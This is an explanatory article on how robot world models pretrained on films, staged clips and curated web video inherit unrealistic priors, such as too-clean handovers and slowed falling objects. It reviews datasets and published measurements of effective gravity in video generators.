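# Behavioural priors that robots inherit from staged and fictional human video

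## How a robot plans with a model learned from video

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often as video, from what a camera has recorded so far and sometimes also from an action a robot might take. Robotics laboratories use world models to choose a robot's movements and to test its control software before it runs on hardware. Many begin as general video models, which engineers train on large amounts of web video and then adapt to a particular robot with a much smaller set of recordings, a step called fine-tuning.

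Web video is an unrepresentative sample of the world. Some of it is fictional, depicting invented events, as films and television drama do. Some is staged, with real people acting on instruction or for the camera. Much of it is curated, meaning that somebody selected, cut or edited it before publishing it or training on it. Objects and people in such footage may behave differently from those in an ordinary kitchen, and a model may carry that difference into a robot as a prior, which is what the model expects before it has evidence from the particular scene. Few studies have traced such a difference from the footage through to the robot's behaviour.

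A robot handing a cup to a seated person must decide when to let go. Once the cup is within reach and the person has raised a hand, the robot can let go as soon as fingers touch the cup, or it can hold on until a pull on the gripper shows that the person has taken the weight. The better choice depends on what the person will do in the next second, which the robot cannot yet observe.

### Why robotics turned to video

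The traditional way to predict the effect of a movement is a physics simulator, which simplifies physical law to keep the computation manageable. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators also require laborious preparation of every object and struggle with cloth and other deformable objects. A model that learns from a robot's own recordings avoids the simplifications, but such recordings are scarce because a person usually has to steer the arm by remote control while the robot logs every command. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports about 500 hours collected this way across 22 homes, shops, offices and similar places. By comparison, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings, a ratio of roughly 16,000 to one (Assran,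 Bardes and colleagues, 2025). Runway, a maker of video generators, called video "effectively limitless" when it announced its own robot model in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026).

Video carries no action labels. A clip of a waiter handing over a cup shows an arm moving, but it does not record joint angles or grip force. Engineers can teach the model about actions later, from robot data, or have it infer its own labels from the video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes the second approach, in which the model compresses the change between frames into a small code, called a latent action, that stands in for the missing command. DreamDojo, one of the systems in the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), learns such codes from first-person human video and later adapts to a target robot's commands. Latent actions are an imperfect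 substitute in a handover because the code can mix the waiter's movement with the customer's. Both change the frames, and nothing in the pixels forces the model to separate them.

### Learning from recorded futures

Pretraining, the long first stage on general video, has a simple objective at heart: make the recorded future probable. For each clip the model receives a context (some opening frames, perhaps a caption) and assigns a probability to the continuation that the camera recorded. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log p_model(future | context) over all the clips. That average has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the recorded futures themselves, which no model can reduce. The other is the mismatch between the model's distribution and the recorded one, and it reaches zero only when

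p_model(future | context) = p_recorded(future | context).

The formula depends only on the footage, so the model learns what people film, in the proportions in which its builders sample the films. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 95% of clips where fingers touch an offered cup, the person goes on to grip it firmly, because people who film a handover seldom keep fumbled takes. In real homes, the figure is 70%. A model that fits the footage perfectly will still give a firm grip a 95% probability. More context can make the prediction more realistic. If the opening frames show the person looking at a phone, the model can draw on clips of distracted people, provided it has seen some. The prior affects the prediction most when the scene is ambiguous or the footage contains few scenes like it.

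Few large systems compute that logarithm directly. The video model behind *Cosmos Policy*, a robot controller from NVIDIA and Stanford, learns by removing noise. Engineers add random noise *n* to a clean clip *x*, and the network *D* must recover the original using a text description *c*. The loss is the average of ‖D(x + n, c) − x‖². By starting from pure noise and removing it repeatedly, the network produces new clips that resemble draws from the recorded distribution. V-JEPA 2 instead hides patches of a video and predicts a learned summary of them, so it gives a single prediction rather than a spread of possible futures, though that prediction still depends on the footage.

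Several robot models share their pretraining with commercial media generators. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a robotics model with the same large-scale pretraining as the company's creative models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a robot controller derived from a general model of images, video and audio.

### Comparing imagined futures

To plan, a robot needs to predict how the future changes with its own movement, so its model must estimate p(future | context, action) and not just p(future | context). A model that accurately predicts how handovers usually go may still be unable to predict what happens if the arm moves ten centimetres further. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "world model" for systems that predict how the future changes under a robot's actions or instructions, and excludes those that only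 generate plausible video. Common usage is looser, but the distinction is useful.

Assran and colleagues added actions to V-JEPA 2 by freezing the encoder, which turns frames into internal representations, and training a new predictor on the robot recordings. The predictor takes the recent frames and an action made of seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. It outputs the representation of the next frame.

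A model needs examples of an action to learn its effect, and demonstrations contain only the actions the operator chose. If every operator slows down near a human hand, the recordings contain no fast approach to learn from. Researchers call this a lack of support, meaning that the training data do not cover the actions a planner is considering. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a simulator by restoring the same starting state and executing alternative movements from it. A model trained on demonstrations alone matched its prediction to the right one of 16 outcomes 21.1% of the time, against 6.25% for random guessing. Adding the alternative movements to the training data raised this to 71.3%.

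Once the model accepts actions, the robot can plan by searching for movements that lead to a goal, which it receives as a picture. The planner samples hundreds of candidate movements, and for each one the model produces a rollout, a sequence of events that a model predicts or a robot carries out. The planner scores each predicted result by its distance from the goal picture, samples again around the best candidates, and after several rounds sends the first movement to the arm. The robot then observes the scene again and the search restarts. In Assran and colleagues' tests, each action took 16 seconds of computation, with 800 samples in each of 10 rounds. The robot grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, in two laboratories absent from the training data. Each task had only ten trials per laboratory, and none involved people. For the handover, the goal picture would have to show the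 person holding the cup, and the planner would score the robot's movements partly on how the model predicts the person will respond.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) replaces the goal picture with a learned score. It fine-tunes a pretrained video model on robot demonstrations so that one network proposes a movement, predicts the camera images that will follow, and estimates how likely the task is to succeed from there. The planner samples several proposals and, for each one, generates three possible futures and five success estimates per future. It combines these fifteen estimates and executes the proposal with the best result. Demonstrations alone were not enough to train this planner, because almost all of them succeed. The first version could fail to predict that the gripper would lose its grip on a bag's slider. Further training on 648 real-robot rollouts, including failures, improved the predictions,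 and planning then raised the average score on two hard tasks by 12.5 points.

The robot in these experiments takes about five seconds to choose a movement, then carries it out for two seconds before consulting the model again. A person reaching for a cup can do a lot in that time. While the arm moves, the robot relies on the model's prediction of what the person will do rather than on observation.

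### Predicting video and actions together

A world action model skips the comparison. It builds on video prediction but outputs future video and robot actions together. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, use the name for this design and also for systems that predict the video first and then infer the actions. Ye and colleagues' DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter example, generates both at once, and they write its task as a product:

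p(video, actions | context) = p(video | context) × p(actions | video, context).

Web pretraining fits the first factor. The second factor is inverse dynamics, which means finding the motor commands that would produce the events shown in a given video. For the cup, the model generates a video of a handover that looks right and moves the arm to match.

On familiar kinds of task in new places with new objects, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the work on average. The best competitor, which maps images and instructions to actions and had trained on thousands of hours of robot data, completed 27.4%. Much of what DreamZero inherits from web video therefore appears to be useful. But the robot also acts on errors in the video it imagines. Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from the imagined video, and that the robot "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". DreamZero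 replaces its imagined frames with real ones after each burst of movement, so mistakes do not accumulate from one burst to the next.

Some related systems don't generate video at run time. *Physical AI* (2026) describes GR-1 as learning from predicting frames but needing only its action output when it controls a robot. Some evidence suggests that skipping the video reduces performance only a little. According to the summary in *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026), the FastWAM experiments compared training on video with imagining futures during operation, and the main gains came from the training. If that holds generally, a prior can shape a robot's behaviour without appearing in a generated clip that an engineer could inspect.

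### Testing a policy inside the model

In the third use, a separate policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, chooses the actions. The world model simulates the world. It gives the policy a generated scene, predicts the frames that would follow the policy's action, and repeats this with the new frames until someone can judge the result.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies in Google's video generator Veo 2 after fine-tuning it on robot data. They ran eight versions of a policy on five tasks, had people score the eight-second clips, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also allowed tests that would be risky with a real person.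 When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot made contact with a human hand beside the block, and the researchers reproduced this behaviour on a real robot using props.

A world model that ranks policies well across ordinary tasks may still evaluate them wrongly on a rare or dangerous one. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) separates the usual roles of world models from the question of whether a model can reliably evaluate a policy. The distinction matters in the handover because, if the model always predicts that the person takes the cup cleanly, a policy that lets go too early will pass the test.

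### Four links between footage and harm

For a distortion in web video to do harm through a robot, four things must be true:

1. The footage contains the distortion.
2. The model reproduces it.
3. The distortion survives fine-tuning on the robot.
4. It changes the action that the robot takes, for the worse.

To establish that the footage is distorted, researchers can compare how often people fumble an offered cup on video with how often they do so at home. To test whether the model reproduces the distortion, they can give it neutral opening frames and count the fumbles in the video it generates. If the model also generates too many clean handovers, the footage may be the cause, but it may also be that fumbling fingers are hard to generate. Training otherwise identical models on different footage would better separate these explanations.

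Whether an expectation learned from web video survives in the robot's model depends on which parts of the video model the engineers keep. DreamZero starts from the weights of a web-video model and updates all of its main layers on robot data, so an old expectation may persist or may vanish. V-JEPA 2 keeps its encoder frozen but trains its action predictor from scratch, so web video determines how the robot's model represents a hand, while robot recordings teach it what follows an action. *Cosmos Policy* gives a rough measure of how much survives in general. When training started from random weights instead of the pretrained video model, average success in one simulated benchmark fell by 3.9 points, and the score for folding a shirt on a real robot fell by 18.7. Some of what the model learned from video clearly survives fine-tuning, but these figures don't show whether a given distortion does.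 Heavier adaptation might also remove more. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained their model on 14,640 hours of robot and human-interaction video, about half of it synthetic, before adding any actions.

Suppose a successful handover scores 1, a dropped cup scores 0, and holding on until the person pulls always works but scores 0.9 because it is slower. Letting go at first touch then has an expected score equal to the probability that the person has a firm grip. If the model has learned the invented figure of 95%, the robot lets go early. At the true rate of 70%, that choice is worth 0.7, which is 0.2 less than holding on, a loss that decision theorists call regret. Had the footage inflated the rate only to 85%, the robot would have held on and lost nothing. A planner that compares options can therefore still choose correctly despite an error of that size. A world action model that generates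 a single clean handover and moves to match it has no other option to compare it with.

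## What films, acted clips and curated web video show

Papers that introduce video datasets are a good guide to the distortions in the footage, because their authors usually record where the clips came from and which ones they threw away.

Footage can depart from ordinary life in four ways: people act for the camera; film-makers invent events using stunts, animation or visual effects; editors cut the recording and sometimes change its speed; and people choose what to film, upload and train on. A television scene in which a waiter hands over a cup may involve all four. The customer is an actor who knows when the cup is coming, the steam is a visual effect, the shot ends as soon as fingers touch the handle, and the broadcast leaves out the take in which the cup fell. A model trained on that scene could pick up a different error from each of these departures.

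### People who perform on request

Videos of people doing dull things at home are hard to find online, so Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *Hollywood in Homes*, paid people to make them. They doubted that software trained on internet images would work in the places where robots operate. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where at first nobody took the work for less than $3 a video. Each worker received the name of a room, along with five objects and five actions picked at random, and wrote a short script that used two of each. Workers then filmed themselves acting out the scripts at home. The resulting dataset, Charades, contains 9,848 videos of 267 people, with an average length of 30 seconds.

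Sigurdsson and colleagues' instructions asked for realistic, commonplace activities, but the objects and actions on offer were chosen by analysing the nouns and verbs in 549 film scripts. The clips are also crowded, with an average of 6.8 relevant actions in half a minute. After filming, another worker had to match each clip to its script from a set of options, so the actors had good reason to make their gestures easy to read. Sigurdsson and colleagues argue that the order of the actions still reflects human behaviour, because the writers were imagining a boring, realistic scene. But people may be wrong about what they do at home, and only a comparison with unscripted recordings could show whether the order is realistic.

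*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset, Something-Something, built from much smaller performances. A worker picked a caption such as "Dropping something into something", chose the objects, and uploaded a clip of two to six seconds. The first release had 108,499 clips from 1,133 workers, sorted into 174 categories. The collection had passed 220,000 clips by the time Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018) used it in *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*.

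About twenty of the categories are pretended actions, such as pretending to pick something up or pretending to spread air on a surface. Goyal and colleagues included them because a neural network can often predict an action from the position of the hand alone. If the same hand movement sometimes lifts the object and sometimes doesn't, the network has to use the object's motion to tell the actions apart.

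That works when each clip comes with a label. A model that learns by predicting video may get no label, only a hand that seems to grip a cup and then rises while the cup stays on the table. The physics in such a clip is real, but miming is much more common in acted clips than in real kitchens, where people hardly ever do it. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 partly on Something-Something, without using its labels. The dataset supplied only 168 hours of video, but they drew 5.6% of their training samples from it.

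### Stunts, effects and animation

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2017) built *AVA* from films, though they would have preferred footage of people going about their lives. They found the films by searching YouTube for the names of well-known actors from many countries. They took minutes 15 to 30 from each of 430 films, and annotators labelled what every person on screen was doing, once per second, from a list of 80 actions. The researchers reasoned that within a single shot a competent actor moves more or less as anyone would, however far-fetched the story. They conceded that stories have to be interesting and that films do not reflect the true distribution of human activity.

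The labels give some support to both views. A few common actions far outnumber all the others, as one would expect in life. But 67% of the labelled people are doing something with another person, such as talking or listening, and only 28% are doing something with an object. Judging how far these shares are from real life would require the same figures for real homes, but a robot that has to load a dishwasher would still learn more from the people using objects.

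Gu and colleagues excluded animation but not live-action fantasy. Hollywood2, an earlier dataset they compare with their own, has 3,669 clips from 69 films as different as *Casablanca* and *Men in Black*. Its makers located actions by matching the films' scripts to the video, so the dataset generally includes only actions that the screenwriters mentioned.

Researchers built both datasets to teach software to recognise actions, and both are too small to make much difference to a modern video generator. Newer collections are far larger. For *OpenHumanVid*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) assembled 105,000 hours of video to train generators, from 5,192 films, 4,289 television series and only 192 documentaries, with genres including animation, fantasy and science fiction. They chose these sources because the lighting, picture quality and movement are typically better than in ordinary web video.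 Some smaller collections concentrate on fantastic genres. The dataset behind *FilmTogether* (2026), a system that turns cheap footage into cinematic video, has 124,902 clips, mostly from television. Its categories include space opera and wuxia, the Chinese genre of martial-arts heroes who can leap onto rooftops.

An actor who makes an impossibly high leap in a film may be hanging from wires that a technician later erases. Training treats the clip like any other recording, so the model learns that people can fly by jumping. The surroundings may limit this error. If actors nearly always fly in silk robes among tiled roofs, the model can learn to expect flight only in those scenes. A wire stunt in a plain modern kitchen would be more misleading because its opening frames would look like ordinary kitchen footage.

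### Cuts and changes of speed

Edited video seldom stays on one view for long. Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran a standard shot detector on 1,000 long web videos for *Panda-70M*, and the resulting pieces averaged 4.1 seconds. Some of those splits were mistakes, so they rejoined neighbouring pieces that looked alike. The finished dataset has 70.8 million clips from 3.8 million videos, about 166,800 hours, and the average clip still lasts only 8.5 seconds.

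Suppose a cookery video shows someone starting to pour and then cuts to a full glass. If the software finds the cut, it puts the two shots into separate clips. Neither shows how the pour ended, so the model can't learn that from them. If the software misses the cut, a single clip shows a glass that fills in an instant, and the model learns something false about pouring. Detectors often miss gradual transitions such as fades, which Chen and colleagues had to handle separately.

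Editors also slow footage down for drama and speed it up to save time. *SkyReels-V2* (2025), which describes a film generator from the company Skywork AI, lists altered playback speed among the faults in its source video. Slowed clips may not be labelled, and a model trained on them as if they ran at normal speed would learn that a dropped cup falls slowly.

### What people keep and upload

When Sigurdsson and colleagues searched YouTube for drinking from a cup, opening a refrigerator and reading a book, they got entertaining and often atypical videos. Their explanation was that nobody watches boring videos, so nobody has a reason to upload them. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that although people open doors constantly, a YouTube video tagged as showing a door being opened probably shows something unusual. They count this in favour of films, in which characters open doors on their way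 to do something else.

Tutorials are selected differently. To build *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) took 23,611 physical tasks from the advice site WikiHow, such as pruning a tree, and searched YouTube for instructions on each. They kept at most the top 200 results per task and dropped any video with fewer than 100 views, on the grounds that these are often poor or amateurish. That left 1.22 million videos, or 134,472 hours. In a random sample of 100, 71 were instructional, and most of the others were vlogs, product reviews or advertisements. People who make tutorials want to show the task going well, and the 100-view minimum probably removed some videos that failed to do so. HowTo100M supplied 31.8% of V-JEPA 2's training samples, more than any other source.

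Selecting video in this way doesn't necessarily harm a model's grasp of physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) compared several training datasets for an earlier version of V-JEPA and got the best results from HowTo100M alone. A tutorial in which nobody spills anything still shows accurately how liquid falls, even though it misrepresents how often people spill.

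A short formula describes the effect. Let *r* be how often an event really happens, and *k* the chance that a recording of it survives into the dataset. Then

share of the event in the data = (*r* × *k*) ÷ (the sum of *r* × *k* over all the possible events).

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of real pours spill, and that 95% of clean pours but only 5% of spills end up in the data. The spills in the data are then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of all real pours, and the clean pours are 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Spills therefore make up 0.005 ÷ 0.860, or about 0.6%, of the data, which is about one-seventeenth of their real rate.

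Only the ratio between the two survival rates matters, and here it is 19 to 1. Collecting ten times as much video in the same way would leave the share of spills at 0.6%. A large dataset would still contain many spills, about 5,800 in every million pours, so a model could learn to recognise spills accurately yet rarely predict one. Mild preferences at several stages can produce a ratio of roughly 19 to 1. This happens if the person filming, the uploader and the dataset builder each keep spills at three-eighths of the rate at which they keep clean pours.

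Selection can also favour spills instead, as on a channel devoted to kitchen disasters. If the two survival rates were swapped, spills would make up 68% of the pours in the data. Whether web video as a whole has too few spills or too many therefore depends on the mix of channels, and working it out from the formula requires measured survival rates. Measuring them would require unselected recordings, perhaps from a camera left running in a kitchen.

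Commissioned footage needs a different calculation because someone decides in advance which events to film. Something-Something has six captions for pouring, including one for pouring until the container overflows and one for trying to pour into a container but missing, so that the contents land next to it. If workers had filmed all six equally often, a third of the pouring clips would end with liquid in the wrong place. The actual number of clips per caption varies from 77 to 986 across the whole dataset, but the example shows that staged footage can contain too many failures as well as too few.

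### What the makers of video models disclose

Skywork AI describes the films used to train its video generator in unusual detail. The company collected more than 280,000 films and 800,000 television episodes from over 120 countries, an estimated 6.2 million hours, and added public datasets and video from the web. It then tried to remove much of what makes film differ from real life, including animation, special effects and changes of speed, but its checks on the pretraining data allowed up to 7% of clips to have post-production faults.

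The engineers also classed surveillance footage as a fault. Surveillance cameras are among the few that record people who are not performing, and nobody edits the footage down to the good parts, so discarding it moves the data further from ordinary behaviour. In the last stage of pretraining, the engineers also dropped user-generated video and kept the cinematic material. *SkyReels-V2* credits this with more realistic people, but the improvement it describes is in texture and cinematic quality, which is little evidence that the people behave realistically. None of the filters removes acting, and because the source is films, a filter that did would remove nearly everything.

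The generator is a tool for film-makers, but *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) lists it among the open models in a study of video generation for robots. This does not mean that any robot runs on it.

Other disclosures are harder to interpret. The model in *Recast the Past* (2026) learned from about 8,000 hours of video, mainly from commercial stock libraries such as iStock. Stock clips of families cooking or colleagues shaking hands often feature people hired to pose, but the description of the data gives no count of posed clips. Assran and colleagues list every source for V-JEPA 2 and its hours, but the largest is a general collection of 1.6 million hours of YouTube video. They filtered it partly to reduce cartoon-like material, but films may well remain, since YouTube carries full-length ones and Gu and colleagues found all 430 of their films there.

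For some models built for robots, outsiders cannot tell what the general footage contains. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents a family of NVIDIA world models, reports that 3 billion raw videos from unnamed "diverse data sources" yielded 347.7 million training clips. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* similarly describes the footage behind its robot model, PsiBorg, as diverse internet videos and vision datasets. Films could make up a large part of either collection or none of it.

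Anyone who builds on such a model inherits the uncertainty. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a robot world model by starting from Cosmos 3 and using a video encoder from another family, Wan. The abstract of *Wan* (2025) describes the training data only as billions of images and videos. Someone trying to trace an odd prediction in the robot model back to a film would have to start by searching other companies' archives.

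Robot developers also want footage of hands at work from head-worn cameras. *Cosmos 3* reports 41,300 hours of it, about two-thirds of its data that pairs video with actions, compared with 5,400 hours from robots. The recordings are proprietary. NVIDIA does not say who filmed them, whether it bought them or what instructions the wearers had.

First-person recordings of this kind have no wires or visual effects, and continuous ones have few cuts. But a person paid to wear a camera while washing up is also performing, and the terms of the job can affect what they do. Goyal and colleagues' workers missed the glass because a caption told them to. A worker paid only for finished chores would have a reason to start again after breaking a cup. Tu and colleagues used first-person human video to give their model a wider range of contact between hands and objects. For failures they needed another method,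 so they altered the actions recorded in successful robot runs and had the model predict what would go wrong.

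## Falling objects and playback speed

A slow-motion camera records more frames each second than the finished video will show. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, and a camera running at 240 frames per second captures that fall in 108 frames. At the common playback rate of 24 frames per second, those frames last four and a half seconds. Time-lapse does the reverse. When a camera records one frame every second, a minute of drifting cloud plays back in two and a half seconds. Both finished files are labelled as 24 frames per second.

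A video model usually trains on frames with no record of the camera's settings. In an ordinary clip, each frame comes 1/24 of a second after the last, but in the slowed clip of the cup, the gap is 1/240 of a second. If training treats the two clips alike, the step from one frame to the next doesn't represent a fixed amount of time. The model can still learn to generate smooth motion, because each clip is smooth at its own speed, but it has no fixed speed at which to generate that motion.

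A video's physical frame rate is the number of frames per second of real time that its motion implies, whatever rate the file states. If the stated rate is F and the physical rate is P, everything on screen lasts P ÷ F times as long as it should. The distance an object falls grows with the square of the time, so the effect on gravity is squared too. Effective gravity, the acceleration implied by how fast objects fall in the video, becomes

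effective gravity = 9.81 m/s² × (F ÷ P)².

Ordinary footage can also show objects falling too slowly if software misreads its frame rate. Many phones can record 60 frames per second. If software passed those frames to a model as if they had been recorded at 24 frames per second, effective gravity would be 1.57 m/s², about the same as on the Moon. Dropping the surplus frames first avoids the problem.

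### Estimating speed from the pictures

*The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Visual Chronometer, a neural network that measures how fast generated video runs by estimating its physical frame rate from the frames alone. The researchers trained it on footage whose stated frame rate they could trust, such as recordings from vehicles that synchronise their cameras with other sensors. They used software to add frames until each clip had 240 per second, then thinned the clips to rates as low as 2 frames per second; keeping every tenth frame gives 24. They also averaged neighbouring frames to imitate motion blur. The network learned to predict the logarithm of the rate, so mistaking 12 for 24 counts as much as mistaking 30 for 60.

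The version for common frame rates was wrong by an average of 3.46 frames per second, or 9%, on 4,000 clips from sources outside its training data. Gao and colleagues used it to audit 16 video generators, giving each the same 100 text prompts, all of which required visible movement but did not mention speed.

Every generator's average physical frame rate was higher than its stated rate, so the motion was too slow. The smallest version of Wan came closest, at 26.28 frames per second against a stated 24, partly because its fast and slow clips cancelled out in the average. Its typical estimate was 7.54 frames per second away from 24. LTX-Video ran at roughly half speed, with a physical rate of 46.52 against 24. Among the commercial systems, the average error ranged from 28% for OpenAI's Sora 2 to 58% for Grok Imagine.

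Speeding up all of a generator's clips by the same factor would not correct them, because their speeds vary too much. Gao and colleagues measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the physical frame rate by its mean. The result was 25% to 52% between clips from the same generator. Within a clip, the speed varied by 10% to 17%. In side-by-side comparisons, viewers generally preferred clips re-timed with the Chronometer's estimates to the originals.

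The estimates for individual clips may be rougher than the 9% error suggests. In *Seeing Fast and Slow*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the Chronometer on their own clips and found a correlation of 0.508 between its estimates and the true speed. Their estimator reached 0.735, and a human expert reached 0.880. They attribute the Chronometer's weakness to the lack of high-speed camera footage in most of its training data. A falling ball offers a separate check, because physics determines how long the fall should take.

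### Dropping one ball

An object falling from rest covers a height *h* = ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone who knows the height and times the fall can therefore calculate *g* = 2*h*/*t*².

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, applied this formula to six video generators. They used a graphics program to make pictures of a sports ball between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground. They gave each generator a picture as the first frame and a prompt asking for the ball to fall freely without air resistance, then used tracking software to find the moment of impact. Each generator attempted all 75 drops four times, starting from different random noise each time.

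All six models made the balls fall far too slowly. In the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan, effective gravity averaged 1.81 m/s². A 1-metre drop takes √(2 × 1 ÷ 9.81) = 0.45 seconds on Earth, but at 1.81 m/s² it takes √(2 × 1 ÷ 1.81) = 1.05 seconds, or about 25 frames instead of 11.

The table gives effective gravity in m/s² before and after the researchers sped up all of a model's clips by the same factor. They calculated the factor from 30 of the drops and tested it on the other 45.

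| Model | Mean | Median | Speed-up factor | Median after speed-up | Range after speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 2.43 | 7.24 | 1.40–69.96 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 2.77 | 7.19 | 1.81–76.04 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 2.63 | 7.06 | 1.55–104.64 |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 8.50 | 1.26–29.11 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 2.43 | 7.22 | 1.76–49.15 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.56 | 7.78 | 1.75–321.30 |

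The medians are lower than the means because a few very fast drops pull the averages up. One clip from Wan 14B, for example, had an effective gravity of 59.98 m/s² before any correction.

A model that generates slow falls may still have gravity right, because a video has no built-in scale. If the 1-metre drop represented 5.4 metres, a fall time of 1.05 seconds would be correct. The ball would then have to be more than five times its normal size, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues made that reading less plausible by using familiar sports balls and matching backgrounds. When they also put the ball's diameter, its height and a gravity of 9.8 m/s² in the prompt, Wan 5B's mean acceleration rose only to 2.06 m/s², and the falls from Veo 3 and Cosmos 2B became even slower. Asking for normal speed doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) told eight models to avoid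 slow motion, and free fall still produced the largest errors in the object's path.

The speed-up moves the averages close to 9.81 m/s² but leaves the drops inconsistent. Dividing every fall time by 2.43 multiplies every effective gravity by 5.9, so a drop with ten times the gravity of another still has ten times as much. The researchers also tried a separate factor for each scene, setting it from two of the four attempts and testing it on the other two. They saw no substantial improvement overall, but Veo 3 looks like an exception. With one factor for all scenes, the middle half of its effective gravity values ranged from 4.17 to 13.69 m/s². With a factor for each scene, they ranged from 8.60 to 11.10, with a median of 9.77. Much of Veo 3's error therefore repeats within a scene but differs between scenes.

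The Chronometer's figures suggest that falling objects are slow even compared with other motion. It estimates Wan 5B's frame rate at 32.81 frames per second, against a stated 24. That slowdown alone would give an effective gravity of about 5.2 m/s², nearly three times the measured average. The comparison is rough because one study generated video from text and the other from a picture.

### Dropping two balls

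Two balls in the same video remove the doubt about scale and speed. If they start from heights *h*₁ and *h*₂, then *h*₁ = ½*gt*₁² and *h*₂ = ½*gt*₂². Dividing one equation by the other gives

*t*₁²/*t*₂² = *h*₁/*h*₂.

The ratio of two fall times depends only on the ratio of the drop heights, not on gravity or the units of length and time. A ball released from 4 metres should take twice as long to land as one released from 1 metre, whether the scene is on Earth or the Moon and whether the video plays at full speed or a tenth of it.

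Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested this rule with 50 pairs of identical balls, and the models did not follow it. They also timed how long the lower ball took to reach the ground and how long the upper one took to fall the same distance. The two times should be equal, since gravity accelerates both balls alike. In Veo 3, the upper ball took 6.71 frames longer on average, more than a quarter of a second. It also took longer in the larger versions of Cosmos and Wan, by 4.03 and 2.22 frames, but took less time in the smaller versions, by 2.77 and 4.22 frames.

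No change of playback speed can produce this result. Even if a clip slowed down halfway through, both balls would slow together and would still have fallen equal distances in every frame. However, a ball would also lag if the model released it late, and the prompt didn't explicitly ask for a simultaneous release, so late release may explain some of the difference.

In a follow-up, *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers repeated the two-ball test on newer models, this time starting from photographs of real objects. They scored each clip from 0 to 1, where 1 means the balls obeyed the rule exactly. The best model, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.540, which is the score a clip gets when one of two quantities that should be equal is about 2.7 times the other. The smaller Wan scored 0.220, whereas the two sizes of Cosmos scored almost the same as each other. The newer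 results don't support, as a general rule, the 2025 study's conclusion that larger models handle gravity worse.

### A repair with 100 clips

Thozhiyoor and colleagues partly corrected Wan 5B by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original model unchanged. They trained it on 100 computer-generated clips of a single ball falling at the correct speed, which took about six hours on two graphics processors. Average effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², which shortens the 1-metre drop from 1.05 seconds to 0.56. The same method raised Wan 14B's average from 2.18 to 5.51 m/s².

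The adapter also helped in situations absent from its training clips, so it had learned more than how to speed up one kind of clip. In Wan 5B, the average timing difference between two balls shrank from 4.22 frames to 0.95. Blocks sliding down ramps moved more realistically, and the model's predictions for 361 real videos of falling objects became more accurate.

Objects in the corrected model's videos still fell at only about two-thirds of Earth's gravity, and individual drops ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s². Doubling the adapter's size didn't help. The training clips ended without a bounce, and the researchers didn't test collisions, friction or thrown objects. They also didn't use the corrected model to control a robot.

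Thozhiyoor and colleagues take the success of fine-tuning on so few examples as a sign that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge but weighted it wrongly. This explanation would fit a model that had seen both normal and slowed falls and favoured the slow ones. But fine-tuning might correct a fault with another origin just as easily, so its success is weak evidence about the cause.

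### How much slow-motion footage can explain

Thozhiyoor and colleagues list slow-motion and time-lapse footage as one of four possible causes of the slow falls. Another is that models compress video in a way that smooths out acceleration. Training may also favour clips that look good over clips that move correctly, or a model may learn that a high ball is followed by a lower one without learning the continuous motion between them. They didn't test these explanations against one another.

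A mix of normal and slow-motion footage in the training data could account for the variation between scenes. People often use high-speed cameras to film things that fall, splash or shatter, and a ball in mid-air in front of a fixed camera looks a lot like the start of such a clip. A model that had learned this association would generate slow falls in scenes like that and more normal motion in others. This is a guess about the footage, but it fits Veo 3's errors, which a separate correction for each scene largely removed.

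Slow-motion footage does not easily explain how many of the generated falls are slow. Wu and colleagues describe changes of speed as common in modern video but say that the large training collections consist mainly of normal-speed footage. They give no count for either claim. A model that reproduced this mixture would show most balls falling at normal speed. Instead, half of Wan 5B's drops had an effective gravity below 1.24 m/s², about an eighth of Earth's. For slow motion alone to produce that figure, most of the comparable falls in the training video would have to be slowed. That may be true of dropped balls, but confirming it would require counting the clips.

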